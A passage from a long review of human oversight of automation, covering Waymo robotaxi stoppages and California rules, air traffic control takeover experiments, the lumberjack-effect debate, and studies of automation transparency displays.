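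Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a self-driving car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Smith has argued for four years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. A Level 4 car can reach such a state without human help, while a Level 3 car relies on a person to respond to its requests. Smith suggests that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3. On that view, the remote helpers were part of the design's safety case on 20 December, and Waymo needed enough of them to handle a day when many cars needed help at once.

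### More helpers or fewer questions

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and has advised the US road safety regulator, wants more human capacity. She told the Cyprus Mail that remote staff exist for when the automation does not respond as it should, so the federal government should regulate remote operations and require a backup for catastrophic failures. In the same article, Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, says regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. Cummings and Koopman would both set extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size.

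Waymo chose to reduce the number of confirmation requests from its cars. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, and each car's software uses that information to cross dark signals. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, would let the cars proceed without the human check. He also told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a phone connection, and he blamed regulators for requiring one.

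In the queue example, either raising the staff from 70 to 100 or cutting the requests by 30% stops the backlog from growing. But if a larger blackout produced 200 requests a minute, Waymo would need 400 helpers, most of them idle on an ordinary day. Marking the region instead takes one decision, whether it covers 50 cars or 500, and replaces hundreds of identical answers.

However, a blackout label covers only a problem that Waymo has already faced. An earthquake could combine dark signals with fallen wires, debris and closed streets, and each car might need help for a different reason. Spare helpers would be useful then, if the phone network still worked. Taking cars off the road early would help in almost any emergency.

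Whether Waymo can safely drop the confirmation check depends on how often helpers answer "no". Suppose the cars had asked for confirmation at all 7,000 dark signals. If helpers had answered "no" to one request in 100, dropping the check would have sent cars into 70 crossings that a helper would have judged unsafe. If they had answered "no" to one in 10,000, the check would have blocked streets for almost no benefit. The public cannot tell which rate is closer, because all seven companies refused to tell the senator's office even how often their remote staff intervene.

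### The Fourth of July

San Francisco's next large disruption did not test either remedy. More than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and robotaxis again stopped in traffic lanes. KQED counts more than 30 Waymos stuck in the event's only parking area. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports about a dozen affected and attributes the problem to traffic, crowds and unexpected road closures. Some cars sat for so long that their batteries ran out. Tow trucks got stuck in the same jam, and some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*.

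Waymo had prepared for the evening by cutting its service near the waterfront and posting a representative in the city's emergency centre, as Lautier notes in *Des robotaxis Waymo à court de batterie bloquent San Francisco*. The preparations fell short because too many cars were still in the area when traffic stopped moving. No report attributes the problem to a queue for remote help. Neither an immediate answer from a remote helper nor more confident software can get a car out of a street with no free space.

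Lurie then asked the state to require companies to clear stuck cars from traffic lanes, adapt their routes and service during an emergency, share live data with the city, and prove beforehand that their cars can handle large events. Barmann quotes him in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026) as wanting companies to "prove it before you deploy it". Waymo replied that it had successfully served other big events in the city, including World Cup matches and the Super Bowl.

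### California's new rules

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had already tightened its rules that spring. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* lists a 30-second limit for answering first responders, and training and permit requirements for remote staff. Local emergency officials can order robotaxis out of an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. A city could have used that power on 20 December, when most of the cars could still move, but in a jam like the one on 4 July, a car can receive the order and be unable to leave.

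None of the listed rules sets a number of helpers. A state senate bill, SB 1246, would limit how many vehicles one remote operator may monitor at a time, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. Such a limit fits Waymo's system poorly because its helpers answer requests and do not monitor cars. Even a requirement for many helpers per car might be inadequate in a large enough blackout. A limit on how long a car may wait for an answer during a surge would address the December failure more directly. Companies would have to show in a test that they can meet it.

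In October 2026 California announced penalties for companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026). Thirty minutes is a long delay for a fire engine, and the car in Austin would have been well under the limit.

The following month the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard", as Kelety reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway driving across the country. The department acted because the robotaxis had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. This was the opposite of the December failure, and it points to a risk in any plan to cut the number of questions, since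 a car asks for help only when its software registers that something is unclear.

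## Air traffic control experiments: taking over after automation misses a conflict

When automation misses a problem, it doesn't alert the operator, who has to notice the problem unprompted. Accident reports show how particular crews coped, but not how the same crews would have done with different automation. In a simulation, researchers can make the automation miss the same event for many people, vary how much of the work it does, and time how long each person takes to step in.

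*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested how 204 students at the University of Western Australia took over an air traffic control task after automation missed a conflict. It examined whether people take over more slowly from automation that does more, and whether their workload, fatigue or trust a few minutes earlier predicts how well they take over.

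### Two versions of the same assistant

Each student controlled a sector, a block of airspace that typically held eight aircraft. They accepted aircraft on the way in, handed them off on the way out, and watched for conflicts. Two aircraft are in conflict if they will come within 5 nautical miles of each other with less than 1,000 feet between their altitudes. To find a conflict by hand, the student had to spot two aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and judge how close they would come.

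After training and half an hour of manual practice, the students worked through three 30-minute scenarios with automation. These contained 30 conflicts and 18 near misses, in which two aircraft came close but stayed legally separated. The automation handled 24 of the conflicts and missed six.

Half the students had a version with a lower degree of automation, which highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. It also highlighted near misses, so students had to decide which pairs needed action. These students were in the loop, since conflicts remained until they acted. The other half had a higher-degree version, which resolved conflicts itself by telling one aircraft to climb 1,000 feet and recorded this in a log. They were on the loop, supervising the automation.

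When the automation failed, the highlighting version left the conflicting pair unmarked, and the resolving version left both aircraft at the same altitude. The screen still showed the automation as active, and an alarm sounded only after the aircraft had come too close.

Students with the resolving version took 12.1 seconds longer, on average, than those with the highlighting version to resolve the conflicts the automation missed. An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the required separation. But the two groups' times overlapped considerably. The reported effect size implies that, if the times followed bell-shaped distributions, a randomly chosen student with the highlighting version would be faster than one with the resolving version about 63% of the time.

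The resolving group was not significantly less likely to resolve a missed conflict. The response times cover only conflicts that students resolved, so the delay applies only to successful interventions.

Students with the highlighting version also raised more false alarms, by intervening in near misses. In the simulation, this only triggered a warning sound. A real controller would have changed an aircraft's altitude unnecessarily, which takes time and could create another conflict. The false alarms also make the 12-second result harder to interpret, because someone who is quick to intervene will catch real conflicts sooner but also make more mistakes. Part of the difference could therefore come from a greater readiness to act rather than a better understanding of the traffic. The researchers did not measure situation awareness, which might have distinguished between these explanations. They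 also had no group working without automation in the main scenarios, so the experiment does not show how either version compares with having no automation.

### Workload, fatigue and trust as warning signs

Every three minutes the simulation paused, and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement with the task from 1 to 10. The automation's failures happened roughly three minutes after some of these pauses. For each failure, the researchers averaged the student's last two ratings and compared the result with that student's average across the session. They also compared each student's average with everyone else's.

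Three of the four ratings predicted whether a student would resolve a missed conflict. The reported effects are on the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The last column below applies them to a hypothetical student who normally resolves 80% of missed conflicts, or odds of 4 to 1.

| Rating one point above the student's own average | Odds of resolving a missed conflict | Success rate, if normally 80% |
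|---|---|---|
| Workload | Divided by 1.75 | 70% |
| Fatigue | Divided by 1.40 | 74% |
| Trust | Multiplied by 1.36 | 84% |

Students who were more tired than the others also did slightly worse, with their odds of success divided by 1.13 for each point on the tiredness rating. In the combined analysis, none of the ratings predicted how quickly students responded, and engagement predicted neither speed nor success.

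The effects looked stronger with the highlighting version. A one-point rise in workload divided the odds by 2.02 in that group and by 1.51 in the other, and fatigue and trust had a significant effect only in the highlighting group. But a model that allowed the effects to differ between the versions fitted the data no better than one that did not, so the experiment does not show that lower-degree automation makes people more vulnerable to fatigue.

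Trust had the opposite effect from what the cruise ship and Tempe cases might suggest. Griffiths and colleagues think that rising trust may have reflected a better sense of what the automation would do. Trust ratings may also have partly reflected how alert participants were. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, participants' trust in an automatic aid fell from session to session as they grew tired. They still used the aid fairly sensibly, rejecting about 20% of its valid cues and accepting about 25% of its invalid ones. The air traffic researchers analysed each rating in a separate model, so their results cannot show whether trust matters after accounting for fatigue.

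The ratings are also weak evidence that a student's state of mind affects how well they detect conflicts, because a busy few minutes can both raise the student's workload and make the next conflict harder to see.

### Findings that did not repeat

The team had already run a similar experiment with 102 students, using only the version that resolved conflicts (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2024, *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails*). Students responded more slowly after their trust in the automation rose. Among those who already trusted it most, responses were almost 10 seconds slower for each point that trust rose. Students who were less tired than average responded faster when their fatigue increased. Workload had no effect.

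None of these results held in 2025, when the same number of students used the same version. Trust and fatigue no longer predicted anything, but workload now predicted whether students resolved a conflict. The researchers note that the 2025 students reported more fatigue and workload, which may have hidden one of the earlier effects and revealed the effect of workload.

Chance is another possible explanation. The combined 2025 analysis tested four ratings against two measures of performance, success and speed, each in three ways, for a total of 24 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about one test would be significant even if the ratings predicted nothing. Four were significant, all for success, so chance probably doesn't explain all of them. But an employer who had built a monitoring system on the earlier findings would have been tracking the wrong signs.

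### The higher the tree

The 12-second delay fits a pattern that researchers call the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues pooled the results of 18 earlier experiments and concluded that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails.

Most of the 18 experiments did not report how large their effects were, so the researchers worked with rankings. For each experiment they ranked the versions by how much the automation did and by how well people performed, then calculated how far the two rankings matched. Leaving aside a correction for ties, the measure is

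τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

The correlation runs from 1, when more automation always goes with better performance, to −1, when it always goes with worse. The average was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for performance after a failure. Situation awareness also tended to fall with more automation, with an average of −0.29, but the results varied. Five experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

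These averages show the direction of an effect but are a poor measure of its size, because an experiment that compares just two versions can only score 1, 0 or −1, whether they differed by a second or a minute. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured how people performed after a failure.

The meta-analysis also proposed that the harm increases at the boundary between analysing information and choosing an action. Human-factors researchers divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Once a machine chooses the action as well as helping with the first two stages, the person no longer has a reason to work through the situation, and so understands it less well if the machine fails. In the six experiments that compared automation on either side of this boundary, the average for routine work rose to 0.68 and the average after failure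 dropped to −0.90. Not all six measured performance after a failure, so the second figure comes from only a few experiments.

One of the two air traffic assistants highlights, while the other acts. A combat flying task gave a similar result. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets, and the pilot decided whether to release weapons. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task with this arrangement than with full automation, and they made fewer tracking errors than with manual control.

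Whether a slower takeover is a price worth paying depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose that it fails on a fraction f of conflicts, that the higher-degree version saves B seconds on each conflict it handles, and that it costs C seconds on each one it misses. It saves time overall if

(1 − f) × B > f × C

In the experiment, f was 0.2 and C was about 12 seconds, so the resolving version would have to save at least 3 seconds per routine conflict. If it missed only one conflict in a thousand, it would need to save only about a hundredth of a second.

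That sum makes very reliable automation look better than it is, because it counts every second equally, even though a late response to a missed conflict could lead to a collision. It also holds C at 12 seconds as failures become rarer. People often miss the first failure they encounter and do better afterwards, and these students saw six failures in an hour and a half. A controller who has not seen one for a year might take much longer.

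### The objection from the control room

Most of the evidence in the meta-analysis comes from students doing simplified tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the meta-analysis's predictions on licensed nuclear power plant crews in a full-scale control room simulator. The crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer assistance. During the tests, a valve failed to close.

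With more automation, the crews did not handle the stuck valve significantly worse, and their workload did not fall. Their situation awareness, as the study measured it, improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they also ask why design guidance still relies on a model whose predictions they doubt.

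Three of the meta-analysis's four authors answered them. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), made five objections:

- The valve failed, not the computer that was assisting the crew. A working assistant might well help people deal with a broken valve.
- The awareness test asked operators which plant readings had been important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
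- The operators themselves reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation.
- Only eight crews took part in each condition, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.
- The study did not measure routine performance, which is half of the supposed trade-off.

The fourth objection is weaker now, because Jamieson and Skraaning later added data from two more test scenarios. This raised the study's statistical power to 94%, and they still found no significant effect on response time or task performance. They also replied that no measure of situation awareness has been properly validated for this kind of plant, and that the meta-analysis itself included indirect ones. Neither reply shows that their questionnaire measured what operators knew when the valve stuck. The operators' ratings are also a problem for Jamieson and Skraaning, although people may dislike unfamiliar automation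 for reasons unrelated to how well they would take over from it.

The first objection is about what counts as an automation failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2024) argues that researchers have defined the term either too narrowly or too broadly, and uses three aviation incidents to show what the narrow definition leaves out. A definition limited to faults inside the automation would exclude both 737 MAX crashes, for example, because MCAS was working as programmed on false sensor data. For an operator, the stuck valve in the nuclear simulator was as much an automation failure as a missed conflict is, because it prevented the computer from going on to the next step of its procedure and the crew had to deal with the problem.

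However, a procedure that stops partway is likely to attract the crew's attention, while a missed conflict looks like any other pair of aircraft. The experiments' results may therefore conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Automation that acts by itself could make people slower to notice a silent failure without making them worse at handling one they can see. That would explain both the students' delay and the crews' steady performance, but no experiment described so far has tested it directly.

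The student results also cannot be applied directly to working controllers. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* uses a simulation based on a training sector from ENAC, the French civil aviation school. It keeps more than 15 aircraft on the screen, about twice as many as the students had, with up to three conflicts to solve at once. Of the 18 pooled experiments, the closest to real work is a 2005 study by Metzger and Parasuraman, which tested 20 experienced controllers with and without an aid for detecting conflicts. The controllers performed better with the aid when it worked. When it was unreliable, they tended to do better without it, but that difference was not statistically significant.

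### Letting the system adapt

If people take over badly when they are tired or overloaded, the system could adjust their work before a failure happens, which researchers call adaptive automation. It might hand tasks back to an operator who has become too detached, take tasks from one who is overloaded, or reschedule the work without changing the automation.

The difficulty is knowing when to switch. A system that waits for the operator's performance to drop reacts too late. Heart rate or eye movements could give earlier notice, but Griffiths and colleagues caution that such signals do not always reliably indicate a person's mental state. Their method was to ask people, which worked in a simulation that could pause every three minutes, but real air traffic cannot be paused this way.

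There is some reason to keep trying, because in the 2025 experiment about 85% of the variation in response times and 63% of the variation in success was between different failures handled by the same student, rather than between students. Choosing better operators would not reduce this variation. However, some of it will have come from differences in how hard the conflicts were to spot, and the ratings predicted only part of the rest.

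The experiments also leave it unclear whether the system should switch to more automation or less. Students were less likely to catch a missed conflict when their workload had risen, which suggests giving them more help, but more automation made them slower to respond when it failed. Reducing the traffic or bringing in a second controller would lower the workload without this drawback. A switch also gives the operator something new to notice, as the change to alternate law did on Air France 447. Griffiths and colleagues measured what might trigger a switch but never made one, so their results do not show that switching helps.

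### Tools for checking the automation

A simpler remedy is to give operators a tool for checking the automation's work. Bowden, Long and Loft studied this in *Reducing the Costs of Automation Failure by Providing Voluntary Automation Checking Tools* (2024). The automation keeps doing the routine work, and operators can use the tool whenever something looks doubtful.

Eight aircraft in a sector form 28 pairs. A controller can quickly dismiss most of them because the aircraft are at different altitudes or flying apart. For the few that remain, a tool that calculated how close two aircraft would come could replace a difficult judgement with a quick reading. The tool would help less with choosing which pair to check, and a student whose automation has just resolved eight conflicts in a row has little reason to check the ninth.

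The Royal Majesty's second position receiver was in effect a voluntary checking tool, and it did not prevent the ship's grounding. So a tool like this probably works best with a rule about when to use it, such as once for every pair of aircraft converging at the same altitude. Following the rule would take up some of the time that the automation saves.

### Practising by hand

Bainbridge recommended a period of manual control in every shift, and the airline industry now gives similar advice. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* quotes guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, that constant use of automation "does not strengthen pilots' knowledge and skills in manual flight operation". IATA warns that relying on automation constantly could also make pilots slower to recover an aircraft from a dangerous state, and recommends regular manual flying.

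The student experiments suggest that practice will not solve the whole problem. Everyone in the 2025 study had spent half an hour resolving conflicts by hand earlier in the same session, so lost skill is unlikely to explain why the group using the resolving version was slower. Before that, they had spent an hour judging 560 pairs of aircraft for conflicts. Students in the earlier study had not done this, yet those using the resolving version performed about equally well in both studies. The extra hour therefore made no visible difference to how people coped when the automation missed a conflict, although the comparison is rough because the studies took place at different times.

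Manual practice trains people to resolve a conflict they have found. To get better at finding conflicts that the automation has missed, they would probably have to practise supervising automation that fails occasionally and unpredictably. Air France's exercise for unreliable airspeed could not give pilots that practice, because they knew it was coming.

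## Transparency experiments: showing operators what the automation is doing and why

A checking tool helps only if the operator thinks to use it. A transparent display always shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. The best evidence for such displays comes from experiments in which people judge a machine's advice. Fewer experiments have tested whether transparency helps people recover when automation fails and they have to do its work themselves.

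Researchers use "transparency" in two opposite senses. For a remotely controlled robot, it can mean that the operator hardly notices the machine and feels present at the remote site. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) calls this "seeing-through" and contrasts it with "seeing-into", which makes the machine's workings visible. Seeing-into is the sense that matters for supervising automation.

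### Three levels of information

The most widely used guide to what a transparent display should contain is the Situation-Awareness Agent-based Transparency model, or SAT, which Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. An agent here is software or a robot that pursues a goal with some independence. The model has three levels, each of which adds to the one before:

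- Level 1 shows the agent's goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- Level 2 adds the reasoning behind them.
- Level 3 adds the outcomes the agent projects and how uncertain they are.

The levels correspond roughly to the three parts of situation awareness: perception, understanding and anticipation.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) uses a display from the University of Western Australia on which a person chooses which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. A vehicle is better if it arrives sooner, is harder to detect and burns less fuel, and each mission weights these qualities differently. Bad weather and other hazards on a vehicle's route change its figures. A decision aid called the Recommender does the calculations and proposes one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B.

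Suppose arrival time counts for 80% on one mission. A ground vehicle would take 32 minutes. A drone would take 26, but a thunderstorm on its route adds 14, making 40, so the ground vehicle is the better choice. At level 1, the screen shows the ground vehicle as Plan A. At level 2, it also labels the ground vehicle "Better" on time and shows bars for the two travel times, 32 and 40 minutes. At level 3, it adds a storm symbol above the drone's bar and marks the 14-minute delay separately from the original 26 minutes.

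The extra detail makes errors easier to find. If the Recommender overlooks the storm, it gives the drone 26 minutes and wrongly proposes it as Plan A. On the level 2 display, the person sees a plausible bar and has to check it against the map. On the level 3 display, the storm symbol is missing from the bar, much as the box around the pedestrian was missing in Wang and colleagues' driving simulator. If the Recommender adds 10 minutes instead of 14, its figure is wrong but Plan A is still right.

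Researchers do not apply the levels consistently. In a later experiment with nearly the same display, level 2 included showing which hazards the Recommender had considered. Gegoff and colleagues' display also left out uncertainty, which belongs to level 3. Two experiments described as testing "high" transparency may therefore have shown people different information.

### What the reviews found

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases for experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. Of 1,575 papers, 17 met their criteria, the oldest from 2014. Nine were military, and most of the rest concerned cars, civil aviation or civil defence. The researchers grouped the studies by what participants had to do.

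| Participants' task | Studies | Performance with more transparency | Situation awareness | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to the automation's proposals | 6 | Usually better at telling good proposals from bad; response times mixed | Measured once, with mixed results | No change |
| Supervise the automation and step in | 5 | Mostly better, with exceptions | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower; higher in one study |
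| Only monitor | 6 | Rarely measured | Mixed | Mixed |

Only two of the 17 studies found that transparency raised workload. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the display, and in the other they had more text to read. This is reassuring, since the extra information could easily have overloaded people.

The evidence is weaker than one might expect from the number of studies. Twelve studies used students or other non-experts, sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176, and only five studies measured awareness, workload and performance together. Results also depended on the measure used. In a study of helicopter crews working with drones, transparency improved awareness as measured by factual questions asked while the simulation was frozen, but not as measured by participants' own ratings.

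The 17 studies reported their statistics too unevenly for van de Merwe and colleagues to calculate an average effect, but Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) did calculate one in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), which shares an author with the meta-analysis, transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, both in normal operation and when the automation failed. It also improved situation awareness and made people depend on the automation more, which helps when the automation is right but is a risk when it is wrong.

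In another, less favourable meta-analysis, *The Effects of Automation Transparency on Human Performance* (University of Toronto, 2023), Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. There may still be an effect that ten studies with varied tasks were too few to show. But the size of the average benefit clearly depends on which experiments are included.

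### Better at accepting good advice

Gegoff and colleagues tested whether transparency still helps when the quality of the advice varies. Their 193 participants, students and local residents, each completed 120 missions. The Recommender was right 65% of the time for half of them and 90% of the time for the other half. Within each group, half had the level 2 display and half the level 3 display. Participants had up to a minute to pick a plan and also judged whether the Recommender's information was accurate.

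With the level 3 display, people correctly accepted good advice and correctly judged the information behind it 94% of the time, compared with 88% with the level 2 display. They also made correct decisions faster, in 13.5 seconds instead of 18. The gain was largest with the unreliable Recommender. People who saw less detail tended to reject its good advice along with the bad, while those who saw more could tell which advice was sound.

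The level 3 display did not help people reject wrong advice. With the reliable Recommender, they rejected 65% of wrong plans on the level 3 display, even though it contained the evidence against them, and 67% on the level 2 display. With the unreliable Recommender and the level 3 display, they rejected 76%. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people checked the details less carefully once the advice had proved dependable, but they did not track where people looked, and the statistical evidence for a difference between 65% and 76% is fairly weak.

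A more reliable aid can leave fewer errors overall even when people accept a larger share of its wrong plans. If every error by the Recommender produced a wrong plan, the 90% reliable version would propose 10 wrong plans in 100 missions, and people would accept 3.5 of them. The 65% reliable version would propose 35, and people would accept 8.4.

The automation failed in this experiment, but participants never had to take over from it. Every trial required a decision, Plan B was already on the screen, and participants could reject the advice with one click. After each mission, they also learned whether the Recommender had been right, which few operators find out.

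In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, the same research group again had people choose between vehicles with an aid's advice, but added time pressure (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024). According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), more transparency helped people tell right advice from wrong without slowing them down or adding to their workload. However, it also made them more inclined to agree with the aid, and most of the improvement came from accepting good advice.

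Those two findings sound contradictory, but a standard measure of discrimination, d′, allows both:

d′ = z(share of good advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. If people's acceptance of good advice rises from 80% to 90% while they still accept 35% of wrong advice, their d′ rises from about 1.2 to 1.7, although they catch no more errors. For an operator whose job is to catch errors, the share of wrong advice rejected is a more useful measure than d′.

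The time limits in these experiments were also long compared with the time available in many emergencies. Even the faster group in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment took 13.5 seconds, several times as long as the Tempe operator would have had if she had been watching the road.

### Confidence, instructions and choice

If people check reliable advice too little, the automation could indicate when to check. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested this with 131 students and a Recommender that was right 75% of the time. For half of the students, each piece of advice was labeled with the system's confidence, either "somewhat" or "highly" confident. More transparency again improved decisions, but the labels made no overall difference. When the label was "somewhat", students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice. Similarly, in an earlier study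 of pilots dealing with icing, many simply disagreed with the system whenever its confidence was low.

Pharmer and colleagues also found no benefit from confidence ratings in a simulation where a ship had to avoid another vessel. They had more success when they explained the decision aid before the task began. They told 72 students that it weighed safety, efficiency and the collision rules, and the students followed its advice more often and kept a safer distance than participants in an earlier experiment. An explanation given in advance takes no time in an emergency. But the researchers had also changed the aid to account for the collision rules, so the students' improvement may have come partly from finding its advice more sensible.

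Students in the ship task had to choose and enter a turn, including on the 4 of 32 trials when the aid recommended the wrong direction. This is closer to taking over than picking Plan B is, although the simulation paused while they did it and they could not correct the turn afterwards.

Work from 2025 suggests that a transparent display does not help everyone equally. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that it improved decisions for people who scored higher on a measure of attention but not for those who scored lower. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) compared a fixed display with one that let people choose how much detail to see, and found that the choice did not improve accuracy. Operators who are tired or busy may have little attention to spare for the display, which is a concern because they are also more likely to miss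 a failure.

### Licensed operators in a nuclear control room

The best evidence on operators who have to act comes from three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson, whose work on the degree of automation featured in the dispute over the lumberjack effect. In all three, licensed nuclear operators had to run a simulated plant and deal with upsets, not just accept or reject advice. Van de Merwe and colleagues include the experiments in their review.

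The first two experiments made individual parts of the automation more visible. The displays showed automatic activity next to the component it affected, operators could open detailed views of controllers and programs, and the system gave spoken and visual messages about what it was doing. Operators responded faster to minor and major upsets, noticed more process deviations, completed more of their goals and found the work less complex.

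The experiments had different results for situation awareness. In the first, the messages showed which equipment had failed but not why, and the operators' ratings of their own awareness did not change. In the second, the ratings improved when the messages showed both what had failed and why. The kitchen robot experiment had a similar result for people identifying a fault, though self-ratings are weaker evidence than correct answers.

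The third experiment used a very different kind of automation, an agent that carried out a cold start-up of the whole plant. The operators watched it and stepped in if it was interrupted. One group had to use the plant's readings to infer what the agent was doing. The other also had separate displays listing the agent's past and current actions, its alerts and its next steps. The extra displays made no difference to workload, awareness or the goals operators achieved, but operators who had them noticed fewer deviations in the process and checked the plant's information less often.

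Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the extra displays drew attention away from the plant, which the operators had to monitor along with the agent. If so, the remedy is to put the information where operators are already looking. The Royal Majesty's officers had the opposite problem, because the warning letters were on a screen behind a wall. But the third experiment changed the automation as well as the display, so its result may also mean that transparency helps less with an agent that runs everything.

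Operators in these experiments had to act when something in the plant failed or the agent needed help, so the results are much better evidence about recovery than those from experiments where operators chose between two plans. However, the review mentions equipment failures and system upsets, not automation that kept doing the wrong thing without indicating a problem. An operator who gets a message naming the failed equipment does not have to discover the failure unaided.

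### Pilots and automation that hands tasks back

The US Army's aeromedical laboratory studied the moment when control passes between aviators and automation in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-four Army aviators did four cockpit-like tasks at once: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, tracking a moving target and balancing fuel tanks. Software estimated their workload from the combination of tasks under way, took over a task when the estimate rose too high, and gave one back when the estimate fell too low.

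Each pilot flew four ten-minute sessions. In two of them, a transparent panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for switching, and in the other two it was hidden. Handoffs were either voluntary, where the software suggested a change and the pilot decided, or forced, where the software made the change and the pilot could not overrule it.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent panel increased workload and reduced situation awareness, and they recommend hiding it by default in busy phases of flight. But their averages do not clearly support this. The table below combines the voluntary and forced sessions. Higher scores are better, except for workload.

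| Measure | Panel hidden | Panel shown |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload, out of 100 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Score for watching warning lights | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Understanding the current state, out of 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Anticipating what comes next, out of 1 | 0.29 | 0.63 |

Multitasking, watching the lights and anticipation were all better with the panel, and only understanding was worse. The main analysis merged the measures into combined scores whose positive and negative directions are arbitrary, so a reversed sign could explain the conflict. Until someone resolves it, the study is poor evidence against transparent displays.

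Its result on handoffs is clearer. Pilots averaged 0.84 on understanding when handoffs were voluntary and 0.64 when they were forced. One of the questions was which tasks the software had recently automated, and a pilot who had pressed the switch would find that easier to answer. Still, knowing which tasks the pilot and the software are each doing is part of being ready to take over.

Vogl and colleagues also found that after forced handoffs, pilots spent about twice as much of their viewing time on the fuel task while the software was running it. They interpret this as a lack of trust, but the software was right only about 80% of the time, so a pilot who monitored the fuel tanks was doing what a human backup should do.

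These pilots repeatedly returned to manual control because the software rated their workload as too low. If the automation had failed, they would also have had to deal with a fuel imbalance or a missed radio call. The study is therefore much more relevant to how people resume a task than to how they recover from a failure.

### From rejecting advice to taking over

It is tempting to infer that a display which helps people judge advice will also help them recover from a failure, since both depend on understanding the automation. The inference skips several steps, because recovery depends on all four of the operator's jobs:

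P(recovery) = P(notices) × P(finds the cause) × P(chooses a response) × P(carries it out)

where each chance assumes that the operator has managed the steps before it. Advice experiments test mainly the second step. The request for a decision takes care of noticing that something needs attention, the screen supplies the alternative, and a click carries it out.

Suppose an operator notices half of all failures, finds the cause of 80% of those, and gets through the last two steps 90% of the time. The operator recovers from

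0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36

or 36% of failures. If a better display raises the second figure from 80% to 95%, recovery rises only to 43%. If the display also leads the operator to rely on the automation more, so that the chance of noticing falls from 50% to 40%, recovery drops to 34% and the operator is worse off than before. The experiments that found a bias towards agreeing with advice make this a realistic worry.

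Some studies avoid the problem by having participants act. In two small experiments from van de Merwe and colleagues' review, participants manually steered drones away from hazards. They started sooner when the display showed each drone's flight path and messages made clear which functions the drone could still perform and which the operator had to take over. Such messages help operators choose a response as well as find the cause. In another study, participants had to put a robot back on its track whenever it strayed. Adding written predictions to the robot's reports of what it detected and did improved neither their awareness nor their performance, and increased their workload.

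*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when the aid disappears. The 126 participants moved a ship around a screen to find out which of six other ships was hunting or shadowing it. An aid highlighted the most likely suspect and was right 87% of the time. Half the participants also read a short reason, such as how many of the last 15 moves the suspect had copied. Accuracy rose from roughly 50% without the aid to 75% with it, but the reasons made no difference. When the aid was wrong, people agreed with it 74% of the time if they had read a reason and 68% if they had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

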